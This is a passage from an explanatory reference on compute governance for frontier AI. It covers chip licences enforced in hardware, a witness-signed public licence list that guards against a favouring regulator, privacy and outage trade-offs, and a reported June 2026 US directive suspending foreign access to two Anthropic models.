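An outside auditor would compare licences with meters, chips and electricity, as described earlier, and examine a sample of approvals and refusals. It could also submit test applications to see whether similar developers got similar answers. The issuer shouldn't choose or pay the auditor directly. If the issuer were a government agency, the legislature could appoint the auditor.

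Freezing a licence would usually mean refusing to renew it, because nobody can recall one that an isolated chip has already accepted. A freeze order should name the developer, state the reason and come from somebody other than the issuer. It could also expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it, so that an emergency measure didn't become a permanent ban by neglect.

### A public list of licences

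Even with these duties, an issuer could secretly favour one developer. Suppose a regulator is allowed to issue licences for up to 60,000 chip-weeks each week. It reports issuing 60,000, then privately signs licences for another 5,000 for one developer. The developer's chips accept the extra licences because the signatures are genuine, and the other developers never find out.

A chip could prevent this by accepting only licences on a public list. The design below is this reference's own inference, and it uses the hash tree described earlier:

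1. Each week, the regulator puts all new licences into a tree and signs the root.
2. Several independent witnesses check that the new licences fit within the cap and that nobody has altered earlier lists. They then sign the same root.
3. The regulator sends each developer its licences, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The chip checks those hashes and all the signatures before it accepts a licence.
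5. The regulator publishes the list so that anyone can count the licences.

The witnesses might include a court, a university, a foreign regulator and a body representing rival developers. Chrome and Safari already use a related check, accepting a website's security certificate only if it comes with signed promises that public logs will include it.

To use the extra 5,000 licences, the regulator would now have to list them, which would bring the total to 65,000, and the witnesses would refuse to sign. The regulator could instead take 5,000 chip-weeks from other developers, but they would notice. If the regulator had to give every applicant a signed, dated receipt, these developers could also prove how long they had waited.

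Like Sander and Ta-Shma's tree, the list wouldn't expose licences granted to invented companies. It would also do nothing about older chips that compute without a licence, or about a manufacturer that signed firmware with the check removed.

#### A false list for an isolated chip

A chip with no network connection can't look up the public root, so it has to use whatever root its owner supplies. A dishonest regulator could build a second tree containing the extra 5,000 licences and give its root only to the favoured developer.

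The witnesses make this difficult. Suppose there are five and a chip needs signatures from four. The public root and the false root would need eight signatures between them, but five honest witnesses would provide only five, because each signs one root a week. At least three would have to sign both. In general, if a chip needs k signatures from n witnesses, the number who must cheat is at least:

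2k − n

Requiring signatures from four of the five witnesses is a reasonable compromise. If only three were required, one dishonest witness could be enough to defeat the check. If all five were required, all of them would have to cheat to defeat it, but the illness or refusal of one would stop every chip from renewing its credential.

If enough witnesses cheated, an inspector could still detect the false root later. Each week, the chip would hash the new root together with its previous record and keep only the 32-byte result. The inspector would do the same calculation with the public roots. One false root would change that week's record and every later one, so the two results wouldn't match. The chip would need to process every week's root in order, including those from weeks when it was switched off.

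An owner could also show the chip an old list to hide a recent freeze. This would help only briefly, because the chip would soon need its next licence, which would arrive with a new root.

#### Keeping developers' plans private

To keep training plans private, the regulator could replace each name on the list with a cryptographic commitment that the auditor could open but the public couldn't. It could also divide licences into equal entries of 1,000 chip-weeks. A developer with 29,000 chips would then use 29 entries a week, and outsiders couldn't tell that those entries belonged to the same developer.

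Rivals could still learn something from the total. If it rose from 31 entries to 60 in one week, they might guess that somebody had started a run on about 29,000 chips. The regulator could therefore publish the root immediately and the full list six months later. The witnesses would see the entries at once under a duty of confidentiality. The regulator couldn't change the list in the meantime, because a changed list would no longer match the root.

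After a six-month delay, a 100-day run would be over, so the published list would reveal little about current plans. But the public would have to trust the witnesses until then, and a secret favour they allowed could serve its purpose before anyone else counted the entries. States that consider their total compute secret might reject even delayed publication.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government has already cut off access to frontier AI without any system of compute credentials. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company suspended access for every customer,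 Americans included, because suspending only foreign nationals would have been difficult.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Ten days before the directive, an executive order had set up voluntary government previews of advanced models, but the threshold for coverage was classified.

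RUSI objects mainly that outsiders couldn't see the criteria. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials may demand information or evaluate a model. It also warns that a company negotiating alone with its own government has little power to refuse, and that allies learned from the episode that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives at the G7 summit soon afterwards, but they didn't discuss the directive. The White House and Anthropic were reportedly working on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. By September, business customers were using Fable 5.1, a newer version, according to CX Today's report on Anthropic's data policy. That suggests the suspension was temporary, but it doesn't show when the government withdrew the directive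 or what it got in return.

A know-your-customer (KYC) system might have kept American customers online, because Anthropic could have distinguished them from foreign ones. It would also have made the order easier to carry out. Governments may hesitate to cut off everybody but be much more willing to cut off a list of foreigners, so better identity checks could make orders narrower but more frequent.

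### Objections to a powerful issuer

The June directive is good evidence for the objection that governments would use compute credentials as political leverage. The objection is much stronger for chip licences than for checks at a cloud provider. Washington didn't need credentials to exert leverage over a service run by an American company, since a letter was enough. But licences enforced on chips would also give it leverage over foreign companies that own their chips and keep them in their own buildings.

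Joint signing and public criteria would reduce that leverage, and overuse might too. RUSI expects restrictions like the directive to push other countries towards their own models and Chinese open ones. Egan and Heim similarly argued in 2023 against banning all Chinese access to American cloud services, because they thought a ban would speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. A government that wants its licences to matter in ten years has some reason to use them sparingly, though politicians may give that less weight during a crisis.

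Surveillance is a concern even if the issuer never sees what customers compute. KYC records would include directors' home addresses and dates of birth, and a profile based on "ties" to a country could lead providers to treat people as suspects because of where they were born. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of companies, which already give banks the same details. That holds at a threshold near GPT-4, but less well for the November rule, because a data centre can't know which customers have Chinese parent companies without looking into the ownership of many that don't.

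Compliance costs could also leave large companies with less competition. Banks and other financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect the burden of a compute scheme to be small because its customers are rich, and they cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Compliance spending of $1 million would add 2% to the cost of such a project. But if better algorithms led regulators to lower the threshold until it covered $5 million projects, the same spending would add 20%.

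How the issuer divides a cap among developers may matter more than paperwork. If it based each developer's share on last year's use, a new company would get nothing. It could auction the licences, but the richest developers would probably win. Setting aside part of the cap for newcomers would help if the KYC check kept out subsidiaries of established companies.

Finally, an issuer could shut down chips by accident. Suppose licences last a week, owners replace them only when they run out, and the expiry times are spread evenly. If the issuer's servers fail for two days, about 29% of chips will stop. Spreading out the expiry times limits the damage for a cloud provider with thousands of small jobs, but not for a large training run whose chips work in step, because losing 29% of them could stop the whole job.

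Owners could renew licences three days early, so that chips would stop only if the failure lasted longer than that. A backup issuer could also hold a key that produced only short licences. Both measures would make a deliberate halt slower. A chip that had just renewed early could run for ten more days, long enough for a cluster of 29,000 chips to do another 10^25 FLOP.
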